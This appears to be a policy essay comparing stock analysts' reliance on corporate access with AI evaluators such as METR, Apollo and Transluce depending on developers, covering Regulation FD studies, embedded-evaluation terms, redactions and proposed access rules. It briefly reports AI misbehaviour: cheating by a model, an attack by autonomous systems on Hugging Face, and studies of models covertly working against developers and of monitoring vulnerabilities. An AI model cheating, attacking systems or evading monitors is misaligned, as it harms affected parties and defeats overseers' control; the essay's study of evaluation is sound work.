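Here $F$ is the forecast, $A$ is the actual result, $b$ is the average amount by which the analyst's forecasts are too high, and $v$ is the variance of the errors around that average. Optimism increases $b$, but it also reduces $v$ if managers respond by sharing information.

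Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unbiased analyst's forecasts have a variance of 25, which means a typical error of 5 cents a share, and that each cent of optimism gets the analyst enough information to cut the variance by 4. If the forecasts are $b$ cents too high, the expected squared error is $b^2+25-4b$. This is lowest when $b$ is 2, where it is 21, compared with 25 for the unbiased analyst. A small bias lowers the total error because it adds only its square, while the variance falls in proportion to the bias.

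Clients who knew the exact bias could subtract the 2 cents and reduce the error to 17. The analyst can't publish the corrected forecast because the managers would see it.

Ending the exchange could make the consensus more accurate even if it made every analyst less accurate. If the analysts' errors are independent apart from any shared bias, the average of ten unbiased forecasts has an expected squared error of 2.5, compared with 4 + 1.7 = 5.7 for ten biased forecasts, because averaging doesn't remove the shared bias.

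Lim found that the bias in real forecasts varied between analysts and companies roughly as this theory predicts. But analysts could have been optimistic for other reasons. Hong and Kubik (2003) point out that brokers earn commissions when optimistic forecasts attract new buyers, and that few investors are willing to bet on a falling price. To show that managers rewarded praise, researchers needed evidence that friendly analysts learned more.

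### Did friendly analysts learn more?

Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, tested whether companies favored friendly analysts, using about 20,000 recommendations made between September 1993 and June 2002. They compared the accuracy of each analyst's earnings forecasts, relative to other analysts', before and after the analyst issued a recommendation. If managers were rewarding praise, analysts' relative accuracy should have improved more after an upgrade than after a downgrade.

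Before the ban, they did. After it, Chen and Matsumoto found no significant difference.

This is a good design because an analyst who is merely talented will be accurate both before and after the recommendation. Analysts may also do extra research before they change a recommendation, but it isn't obvious why that should help more with an upgrade than with a downgrade.

The evidence about the ban is weaker. The study had about seven years of data before the rule and only 20 months after it, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect that survived the ban. In its statement, the university concluded only that the rule "may be marginally effective". But the data end before the 2003 settlement over biased research at investment banks, so the settlement can't explain the change.

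### The forecasts that managers liked best

Managers don't always want optimistic forecasts. *The Walkdown to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2001) describes an alleged game in which analysts start the year with high forecasts and then "walk down" to a number the company can beat. The high forecasts support the share price at first, and beating the final forecast raises it again. Companies usually let executives sell their own shares only after an earnings announcement, so this timing suits executives who want to sell.

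Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, tested whether analysts gained from issuing forecasts that pleased management. They used forecasts from January 1983 to June 2000, just before the ban, and compared each analyst's first and last forecasts of a company's annual earnings with the actual earnings. They also ranked the last forecasts of all analysts covering the same company from 0 (least accurate) to 100 (most accurate). The table shows how each pattern of first and last forecasts compared with the rarest one, after adjusting for factors such as experience and how late the forecast came.

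| First forecast | Last forecast | Share of cases | Accuracy of last forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | At or below the result | 26% | Higher |
| Too high | Too high | 34% | Lower |
| At or below the result | At or below the result | 31% | About the same |
| At or below the result | Too high | 9% | (Basis of comparison) |

Analysts who walked down their forecasts ranked about 6.5 points higher than all the others. That is a little more than one place among 21 analysts, about the average number covering a company. It is still much more than the 0.4 points that a typical difference in experience with the company was worth.

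They were also more likely to keep their jobs. Ke and Yu counted analysts as fired if they left the profession or moved from a large brokerage to a small one, which 15% did in an average year. The chance of being fired was about one percentage point lower for an analyst who walked down on half of their companies instead of a quarter. This was in addition to the benefit of being more accurate that year. The measure is crude, since some analysts counted as fired may have left for better jobs.

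Ke and Yu's definition of the patterns could explain part of the link with accuracy, because a last forecast that exactly matches the result counts as "at or below" it and is also perfectly accurate. But they got similar results when they removed the exact matches. Analysts who walked their forecasts down also made more accurate annual forecasts the following year, which the definition can't explain. For quarterly forecasts, the difference the following year wasn't statistically significant.

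If analysts bias their forecasts to keep their access to managers, the bias should depend on what managers want. Mest and Plummer (2003), in *Analysts' Rationality and Forecast Bias*, reasoned that analysts should be less optimistic about figures that matter less to management. Ke and Yu looked at managers' motives instead. The gain in accuracy was about 7.6 points where insiders were selling heavily and earnings were hard to predict, compared with 6.1 where neither applied. The difference was in the expected direction but not large, and it was no longer statistically significant when they measured selling and difficulty on continuous scales. Managers may have rewarded walk-downs even when they had no shares to sell, or something other than access may have produced most of the gain.

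The results were no weaker at brokerages that had no investment banking business. This is evidence against a rival explanation, that analysts were trying to win investment banking business for their employers and learned more from companies as a byproduct.

Ke and Yu's results also complicate Lim's theory. Analysts who stayed too optimistic until the end were less accurate than others, so constant optimism doesn't seem to have earned them useful information. The analysts who walked their forecasts down were more experienced, worked for larger brokerages and were more likely to be "all-stars". Ke and Yu think managers saved their help for analysts investors listened to. If so, the analysts with the best reputations were also the most involved in the exchange.

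### Old classmates

Managers can also favor people they know. *Sell-Side School Ties* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2010) compared the returns on analysts' stock recommendations when the analyst had attended the same school as a senior officer of the company and when there was no such tie.

| | Extra return per year with a school tie |
|---|---|
| US, before the ban | 9.36% |
| US, after the ban | Nearly zero |
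| UK, whole period | 24% |

The British figure is from IR Impact's *IR Papers* (2010), which adds that the UK's rules on selective disclosure didn't change during the study.

An analyst who attended the same university as a company's managers might be better at judging their ability, or might get tips from them. Regulation FD banned the tips but didn't affect what analysts already knew about the managers. These analysts' advantage nearly vanished after the ban, which suggests that most of it had come from tips.

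The end of the internet boom is unlikely to have been responsible, because British markets also fell and the advantage survived there. The UK comparison can't rule out the effect of other American reforms, such as the 2003 settlement. This is still probably the clearest evidence that the ban reduced a kind of favoritism, but it concerns favoritism based on friendship, which may not have required analysts to flatter anyone.

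### What companies could still do

Most companies hold a conference call after they report earnings, and analysts take turns asking questions. Regulation FD doesn't restrict which analysts a company calls on. Transcripts from after the ban show that analysts with more favorable recommendations were more likely to get a turn, and that analysts who downgraded a company became less likely to get one.

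Being called on to ask a question helps an analyst even though everyone on the call hears the answer. The analyst can choose a question that fills a gap in their own research, and the answer may mean little to anyone else. Choosing friendly questioners also helps the company avoid awkward subjects. *Playing Favorites*, a study of how companies run these calls, found that companies that called disproportionately on optimistic analysts tended to underperform later.

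The transcripts all date from after the ban, so they can't show whether companies began limiting who could ask questions because they could no longer give out earnings hints. The University of Washington's list of older tactics includes refusing questions from critics, so this favoritism may have survived the ban without growing.

Brokerages can also get access by doing companies a service. Many organize conferences where their clients meet company executives. In *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (2014), Green, Jame, Markov and Subasi found that analysts at brokerages that hosted a company at a conference forecast its earnings more accurately than other analysts. Their recommendation changes also moved the share price more. Companies may choose hosts that already understand them well, which would produce the same pattern. But the effect on prices was strongest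 in the days after a conference, so the meetings themselves probably helped.

Private meetings are the hardest to study because companies don't have to publish what anyone said. *The Effect of Corporate Disclosure Regulation on Managers' Private Communications* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2022) describes three studies by Eugene Soltes and coauthors that used confidential records of meetings at one or two companies. The companies wouldn't let the researchers analyze what managers had disclosed, apparently because they feared legal trouble. Without that information, researchers can tell who got a meeting, but not whether managers told friendlier analysts more.

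Ali and colleagues instead examined how much price reactions to analysts' reports grew after the Siebel ruling. They grew less for new analysts and for those who had only recently begun to cover the company. This suggests that some of the extra information consisted of minor details that companies could lawfully share, which are more useful to someone who already knows most of the relevant facts. But reactions grew more for reports issued within two days before a company made a public filing under Regulation FD, so some analysts had probably heard important news early, which the rule forbids.

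The extra information seems to have reached more than one or two analysts at a time, so companies weren't just rewarding a single favorite. Legal risk could explain why the information tended to be positive. Investors may sue over an optimistic public statement that turns out to be wrong, but they are much less likely to sue over the same statement made in a private meeting. Executives may therefore be more optimistic in private, even with analysts who never try to please the company.

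### The agencies that kept their access

Credit rating agencies such as S&P and Moody's grade how likely a company is to repay money it borrows by selling bonds. *Are Bond Ratings Informative?* (Ederington, Goh and colleagues, 2018) reports that S&P said it frequently received budgets, forecasts and advance notice of events such as mergers.

Regulation FD originally exempted credit rating agencies, so after October 2000 companies could still tell them things they could no longer tell stock analysts. Jorion, Liu and Shi (2005), in *Informational effects of regulation FD*, found that share prices reacted much more to both downgrades and upgrades after the rule took effect. *Are Short Sellers Informed?* notes that most studies had found little or no reaction to upgrades, while Jorion and colleagues found a small but significant rise after the ban.

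Stronger reactions don't necessarily mean that the ratings became more accurate. Suppose an agency's downgrade reveals bad news that lowers a company's share price by 3% in total. If analysts have already heard most of the news privately and their clients have sold, the price might fall 2% before the announcement and only 1% on the day. If the analysts haven't heard it, the whole 3% drop comes on the day, even though the agency knows the same amount in both cases.

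An old objection to trusting the agencies is that the companies they rate usually pay them. An agency with a legal right to receive secrets doesn't have to flatter a company to get them, but it might still go easy on a customer. Agencies paid by investors used to change their ratings first, which we wouldn't expect if private information were all that mattered. *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness of Issuer-Paid vs. Investor-Paid Ratings* (Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis, 2013) found that this lead weakened after reforms between 2002 and 2006, until each kind of agency sometimes changed its ratings before the other. The agencies paid by companies may have known about trouble early and been slow to announce it, or their rivals may have been better at reading public information.

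### What happened when the exemption ended

In 2010, after the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act removed the credit rating agencies' exemption from Regulation FD. The agencies said this would make little difference. They thought the regulation's confidentiality exemption still covered them because their contracts already bound them to secrecy. Lawyers disagreed about whether Congress would accept that.

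Ali, Li and Kyung tested the agencies' prediction and summarized their results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating Issuance* (2017). Between 2006 and 2014, agencies became more likely to downgrade a company in the five days after it announced its earnings. They seem to have relied more on public information for bad news, which suggests that companies had become less willing to share it privately. The downgrades also came later, so investors got less warning.

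Dodd-Frank also made it easier to hold agencies liable for inaccurate ratings. An agency that worried about lawsuits might have waited for the published accounts before downgrading a company, even if it already knew what they would show. So the delay doesn't prove that the agencies knew less.

Ederington and colleagues compared market reactions to S&P's ratings in the 32 months before and after the exemption ended. They left out rating changes that came within a few days of other important company news. The table shows average price changes beyond those of the wider market. "Negative watch" is a warning that a downgrade may follow.

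| Event | Before the exemption ended | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share price after a downgrade | −2.26% | −0.52% |
| Share price after a negative watch | −3.81% | −0.18% |
| Bond price around a downgrade | −0.54% | −0.41% |

Neither of the later share price figures is statistically different from zero. The reaction of bond prices didn't change significantly.

Ederington and colleagues conclude that the agencies had been passing on private information and then lost access to it. If so, bond prices should also have reacted less, but they didn't. The researchers think this is because regulations and contracts stop some investors from holding low-rated bonds, so a downgrade forces sales even if it contains no news. Bond prices reacted most when a rating crossed the line between "investment grade" and "speculative", which fits this explanation.

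Ratings moved share prices more after the 2000 rule change, when only the agencies had private access, and less after the 2010 change, when they lost their exemption. A worse economy might also explain the stronger reactions, because a recession followed the first change and the financial crisis came before the second. Bad news about a company's debts may frighten shareholders more in a crisis. Ederington and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for each share's usual volatility, but they measured volatility over a year that ended six months before the rating change, so for much of 2008 they were using calmer times as the standard.

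Other studies of Dodd-Frank had mixed results on whether ratings became more informative. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings after the Act, and that their downgrades became less informative. They think the agencies were protecting their reputations, which could make downgrades less informative even if access hadn't changed. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, found that ratings became more informative, except for complex assets. The agencies' private access probably gave them some real information, but these studies don't show that it made ratings more accurate.

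### Which favors can a rule stop?

A ban works best against favors that a regulator can identify. An earnings hint is specific, so the SEC can check whether the company had published that information. After October 2000, the advantage from school ties nearly disappeared, and researchers could no longer detect the reward for upgrades. These gains still depend on enforcement, as the Siebel case showed.

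Writing a rule about managers' attention is much harder, because managers don't have time to meet every analyst or answer every question. If they choose the friendly ones, they can say that those analysts have more clients or ask better questions, and sometimes that will be true. Regulation FD left managers free to choose which analysts to give their time to, so analysts still had a reason to please them, though probably a weaker one than when the reward was private information about next quarter's earnings.

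Rating agencies had less need than analysts to earn access with praise, because their exemption gave it to them by law. But the companies they rated were still paying them, and removing the exemption didn't change that.

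## Does dependence on developers for access bias AI evaluators?

AI evaluators have at least as strong a reason as stock analysts to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. An analyst who falls out with a company's managers can still read its published accounts, but an evaluator has no substitute for a developer's training records and unreleased models. METR has said that this incentive influenced how it ran one assessment. Nothing published shows that it changed a verdict, but no study seems to have measured favoritism among AI evaluators.

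### What the companies have agreed to

Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit reports for a company's approval. In METR's 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, no company had the right to approve the public report. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

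The companies still had a lot of control. They could leave silently, and they could remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note.

The better terms didn't apply to all of METR's work. In June, a month after the pilot report, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post.

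Anthropic changed its terms in October. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's permission, but Anthropic can still require some redactions.

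Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the promise followed an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that analyzes model internals). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes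 many of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of Transluce's agreement.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
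| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, probably, its monitoring | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; a handful of models with raw reasoning traces, selected tests, many transcripts |
| Goodfire | Problems that show up in a model's internals during training | Researchers working inside OpenAI, mainly to inform its own staff |

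In the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It calls this kind of openness about its working conditions "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot.

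Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks in August. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the monitor's logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers that it declined and how this limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

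A rule like this makes sense because employees can be wrong, as Anthropic's staff surveys showed. But it also gives OpenAI a say over the testimony most likely to contradict its official account.

### Who picks the evaluator

A developer that wanted an easy assessment could pick a lenient evaluator. Anthropic has published criteria that should make this harder. It wants evaluators who are experts, own no shares in the company they evaluate, and don't depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic itself decides who meets the criteria.

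Anthropic has chosen Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments deploy AI, as one of its evaluators. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That money could train many evaluators, which the field badly needs. But a firm that earns money by deploying AI has a commercial reason to stay friendly with a leading developer, no matter who pays for the evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

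OpenAI has chosen to work with Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it will tell the public less than an assessment written for outsiders would.

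OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who joins the pilot. It can screen them for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but a company could also use them to keep out a known critic.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both gone back to METR after it criticized them, which is the best evidence against the idea that they prefer lenient evaluators. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. By August, a METR team was working with Anthropic's internal data. On October 22, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI announced its next agreement with METR less than four weeks later.

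METR got more access in both cases. If developers treated evaluators the way managers treated analysts who downgraded their companies, it would probably have lost access instead. But these are only two cases, and both companies had made public promises in September that would have been embarrassing to break.

### What the evaluator gets to see

Even a fair evaluator can reach the wrong conclusion if the developer chooses the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute had this problem with GPT-5.5, even though it is part of a government and doesn't need a developer's money or goodwill to survive. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed an issue with the model's safeguards and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. The institute couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

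During the eleven weeks METR spent on the Anthropic assessment, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Readers know this only because METR disclosed it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding, though it may have guessed what METR would find. It may also have had an innocent reason, such as the difficulty of deciding which experiments count as safety work.

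The terms at OpenAI have drawn more criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, so they may miss problems that staff discuss there but that no evaluator would think to ask about.

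Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee who wants to contradict the company may well keep quiet. METR's 2025 arrangement with Anthropic was better in this respect because METR could contact employees privately.

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but argues that the program doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators, and didn't mention the stronger promise Altman made on September 12. This looks like a retreat to Mowshowitz, who also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

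OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. But narrow access doesn't necessarily bias an assessment, because an evaluator can examine one training run and say so without misleading anyone. The company could bias the assessment by picking a run in which it expects to look good. OpenAI picked its largest reinforcement learning run for METR to examine. An outsider would probably want to look there first, and METR can set its own priorities within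 that run.

### When an evaluator softens its judgment

The most direct evidence that dependence affects evaluators comes from METR's account of its own pilot. METR writes that its need for good relationships affected smaller decisions as well as the pilot's design. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

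Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, and an evaluator with no relationships to protect might have cut the same ones. But if METR was less strict with favorable claims, the report could be too favorable overall even if every sentence in it is defensible. METR doesn't say how it treated doubtful praise.

The missing comparisons between companies may matter more than the missing claims. METR saw how four competitors monitored their AI agents, and a legislator or large customer might want to know which did it worst. METR may have had good reasons not to rank them, since the companies didn't all share the same information, but it lists this choice among the effects of needing good relationships with developers.

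A commenter on METR's post wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That was probably true in the spring of 2026. It has been less clearly true of Anthropic and OpenAI since September, because both have publicly promised to give evaluators access and would have to explain revoking it.

Evaluators can also have personal reasons to judge a company leniently. One member of METR's team for the November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Such a review can catch a wrong number but is much less likely to reveal that an evaluator chose not to ask a question in an interview.

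This conflict will probably come up often, because developers want to hire the people who can evaluate frontier models. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually require people to wait before moving between a company and an organization that assesses it.

Evaluators also face pressure to be harsh. METR is funded by donations, and donors who worry about catastrophic AI risks may be more impressed by an alarming report than a reassuring one. An evaluator that has just moved into a developer's offices might also look for something to criticize, to protect its reputation for independence. So even if outsiders could show that an evaluator was biased, they couldn't assume that the bias was toward leniency.

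### What readers never see

Companies can also make the public record look better than the assessments behind it, even when every evaluator writes honestly. Suppose evaluators begin 100 assessments and 30 turn out to be damaging. If companies can withdraw without public disclosure, and do so in half of the damaging cases and none of the others, readers will see 85 reports, of which 15 are damaging. About 18% of the published reports will be damaging, compared with 30% of all the assessments.

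Redactions are different because readers still get a verdict. Anthropic said its redactions from the November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's list of what it saw but couldn't describe includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, all of which a competitor would want. Mowshowitz regretted the redactions about bottlenecks, because whether anything will slow the acceleration is one of the most important questions in the report.

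METR still published its view, unwelcome to Anthropic, that the company's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. But by redacting the evidence, Anthropic made it much harder for anyone else to tell whether METR had been too lenient or too harsh. METR also noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access.

Transluce faces a stricter limit. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. If the internal model deceives people more often than the released ones, the public report will omit that finding. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so people other than OpenAI's executives will learn about a serious problem if Transluce finds one. Transluce can also take complaints about access or redactions directly to the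 committee.

### Can METR be a check on Anthropic?

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, called the comparison absurd. Bank supervisors work for a government that can punish a bank, and the bank can't opt out. METR can only publish what it finds, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Gyges expects METR's staff to "play nice" because they know this.

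Gyges also thinks METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that if the rules for accountants applied, METR would probably have to turn down the job.

METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to people with a stake in Anthropic. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which was funded by Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety work. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, where its former chief executive now works. More recently, METR received $10 million from a program that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organization.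 Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

Finally, METR is small. Gyges puts its staff at about 35, few of whom work directly on evaluations, against thousands at Anthropic.

Free use of a model to assess the company that made it is closer to a work expense than a gift, because the evaluator would otherwise have to pay the company it was evaluating. But free use for METR's other research is a real benefit. The $10 million grant is large, but METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it probably doesn't depend on that grant to survive. That total doesn't show how many of METR's other donors have links to Anthropic.

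The social ties are harder to dismiss. Personal ties may help METR get frank answers, as with stock analysts and their old classmates, but they could also make it unpleasant to publish something that would embarrass a friend. METR has disclosed the ties, so readers know to be careful, but they don't know how much to discount its conclusions.

In METR's defense, it took no payment for the November assessment, disclosed the job offer and the dropped check, and told readers that most of the best evidence was missing. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either, although OpenAI will cover its computing costs. METR has also published many findings unfavorable to the companies. It reported cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol even though OpenAI had to approve the text. It published its strongest criticism of Anthropic, including the gap Brinsa highlighted between the public and private versions of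 the August report, after Gyges had predicted that METR would be accommodating.

This record makes it very unlikely that METR publishes whatever developers want, but it's weaker evidence against a mild bias. In all of its reviews, METR has agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, even when it thought the company had argued the point badly. METR may well have been right each time, but a company can easily tolerate a reviewer who criticizes its reasoning and accepts its conclusion. Nobody has yet seen what METR or Anthropic would do if METR thought the risk was high.

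Gyges is correct about authority, and METR claims less for itself than Amodei's comparison suggests. METR wrote that its four-company pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It can tell the public and Anthropic's own staff things they wouldn't otherwise know, which can be valuable even without the power to enforce rules. The lack of that power becomes a problem if governments or customers treat embedded evaluators as a substitute for bank-style supervision.

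### How researchers could measure favoritism

A study could look for signs that developers reward friendly evaluators with better access. It would need to record the date of every access request, what the developer granted, and how favorable the evaluator's previous report was, as rated by readers who didn't know how the developer responded to the request. If developers grant 60% of requests after favorable reports and only 40% after unfavorable ones, they may be rewarding leniency.

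To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need nearly 100 requests in each group. In practice it would need more, because a developer's answers to requests from the same evaluator are correlated. METR has published only a handful of reviews of Anthropic. Researchers would also have to account for what the evaluator requested, because an evaluator might make more intrusive requests after publishing a harsh report.

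An experiment could test, without waiting years, whether reviewers soften their judgments when they depend on a company for future work. Researchers could write realistic risk reports and plant errors in some of them, such as a missing survey answer counted as a "no". They would randomly assign reviewers to two groups and tell only one group that the company would decide whether to hire them again. If that group reported fewer of the errors, or described them more gently, the dependence would almost certainly be the cause. The effect might be larger in real life, where reviewers know the people involved.

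To study redactions, researchers would need the redacted and unredacted versions of each report. Independent readers could rate whether each fact makes the company look better or worse, then compare the removed facts with those that stayed in. Drafts would also help, but only with a record of why they changed. METR dropped some criticisms from its 2025 review because Anthropic had fixed the problems, and someone who saw only the drafts might mistake that for favoritism.

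The effect of letting developers choose their evaluators is the hardest to measure, because they don't choose at random. Researchers could have a second evaluator that the developer didn't choose assess the same model with the same access. Competent evaluators often disagree, so a single disagreement would mean little. But if the evaluators chosen by developers consistently found less risk across many models, that would suggest developers were choosing lenient ones.

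Some of this data may soon exist. Transluce has promised to report what extra access it asked OpenAI for, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce will probably make only a few such requests in six weeks at one company.

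## Which access rules would make assessments accurate and fair?

Stock analysts and AI evaluators both need information that only the company they are assessing can provide, and the company wants a favorable verdict. The studies of analysts suggest that private access can make judgments more accurate, and that managers use that access to reward analysts who please them. Both findings probably apply to AI developers.

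The comparison gets weaker after that, because Regulation FD took private access away from people who already knew the companies, while most proposals for AI would extend such access, sometimes to newcomers who may not know which files to ask for.

Unlike a company publishing an earnings forecast, a developer that published instructions for getting past its safety filters could endanger people. It also won't want to publish training methods that a competitor could copy.

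The most important difference is that AI evaluators lack feedback. An analyst who is too kind to a company looks foolish when the company reports its earnings, usually within a few months, and this discourages favoritism. An evaluator who wrongly calls a model safe may never be found out. So AI evaluators need stronger protection against favoritism than analysts did, even if the temptation is no greater.

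There are also far fewer AI evaluators, so their independent errors cancel out less. In the earlier example, ten analysts replaced a company's briefings with their own research, and the expected squared error of their average forecast fell from 0.19 to 0.08. With only two analysts, the same change would reduce it from 0.22 to 0.16.

The objection that private briefings allow unfair trading mostly doesn't apply to AI evaluators. Stock analysts' clients could trade on what the analysts heard before the public knew it, but an evaluator like METR doesn't advise investors. Regulation FD applies to Google and Meta because they are listed companies, but it allows them to share secrets with an evaluator who agrees to keep them confidential. Evaluators would still need rules against trading the companies' shares themselves.

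### Are rating agencies a closer comparison?

For anyone designing access rules, credit rating agencies are a closer comparison than stock analysts. Between 2000 and 2010, companies could give rating agencies confidential information that they could no longer give to analysts. The agencies kept that information confidential and published ratings based on it, which is roughly what METR does with Anthropic. There were also only a few large agencies.

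The history of the rating agencies shows the risk of relying on confidentiality alone. The exemption let companies share secrets with the agencies but didn't require them to, and the companies still chose and paid most of the agencies that rated them.

Credit ratings also get feedback that AI risk assessments lack. Some rated companies go bankrupt every year, so after a decade anyone can count how many bonds rated safe weren't repaid. We can therefore learn something from rating agencies about handling secrets and conflicts of interest, but nothing about how often an AI evaluator's verdict is right.

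### Four possible rules

The table compares four rules on accuracy, favoritism and leaks. The entries are judgments based on the evidence so far, since nobody has tested these rules against each other.

| Rule | Accuracy | Favoritism | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements between a developer and an evaluator | Can be very good, but varies by company and date | High risk: the developer picks the evaluator and can end the agreement | Few outsiders hold secrets, but their security varies |
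| Publication to everyone | Many people can check the evidence, but much of it has to stay secret | Low risk among evaluators, though the developer may choose flattering evidence | Nobody can take back a mistaken disclosure |
| Guaranteed minimum access for accredited evaluators | A dependable floor, if the rule keeps up with the technology | Low risk if someone else assigns and pays the evaluators | More organizations hold secrets |
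| Government evaluators with legal powers | Can demand evidence that a developer would leave out, if they have skilled staff | Less dependent on the developer, but exposed to political pressure | One body holds many companies' secrets and becomes a valuable target |

The rules can be combined, since none is best in all three columns. Developers could publish whatever is safe to publish and give accredited evaluators a minimum level of private access, and a government body could compel them to provide the rest. Developers could also agree to give evaluators more than the minimum.

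**Voluntary agreements** have produced nearly all the deep access evaluators have had so far, so banning them would be a mistake. They have also given governments some good test conditions. According to NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers frequently supplied models with reduced or no safeguards. But developers can stop providing this access.

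**A guaranteed minimum level of access** would give evaluators less reason to please a developer, because they couldn't lose their basic access over a harsh report. Deciding what to guarantee is difficult. Charnock and colleagues note that AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access" for the assessment being done. That is sensible, but it leaves developers and evaluators a lot of room to disagree about what is sufficient.

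A precise list of required access would be easier to enforce, but it could go out of date within a year. A rule written in 2024 might have guaranteed access to reasoning traces but not to information about how much a model can compute without writing anything down. It would be safer to require companies to provide a short list of technical access, answer the evaluator's questions, and explain how they know the answers. METR's most useful discovery about Anthropic's training came from such a question.

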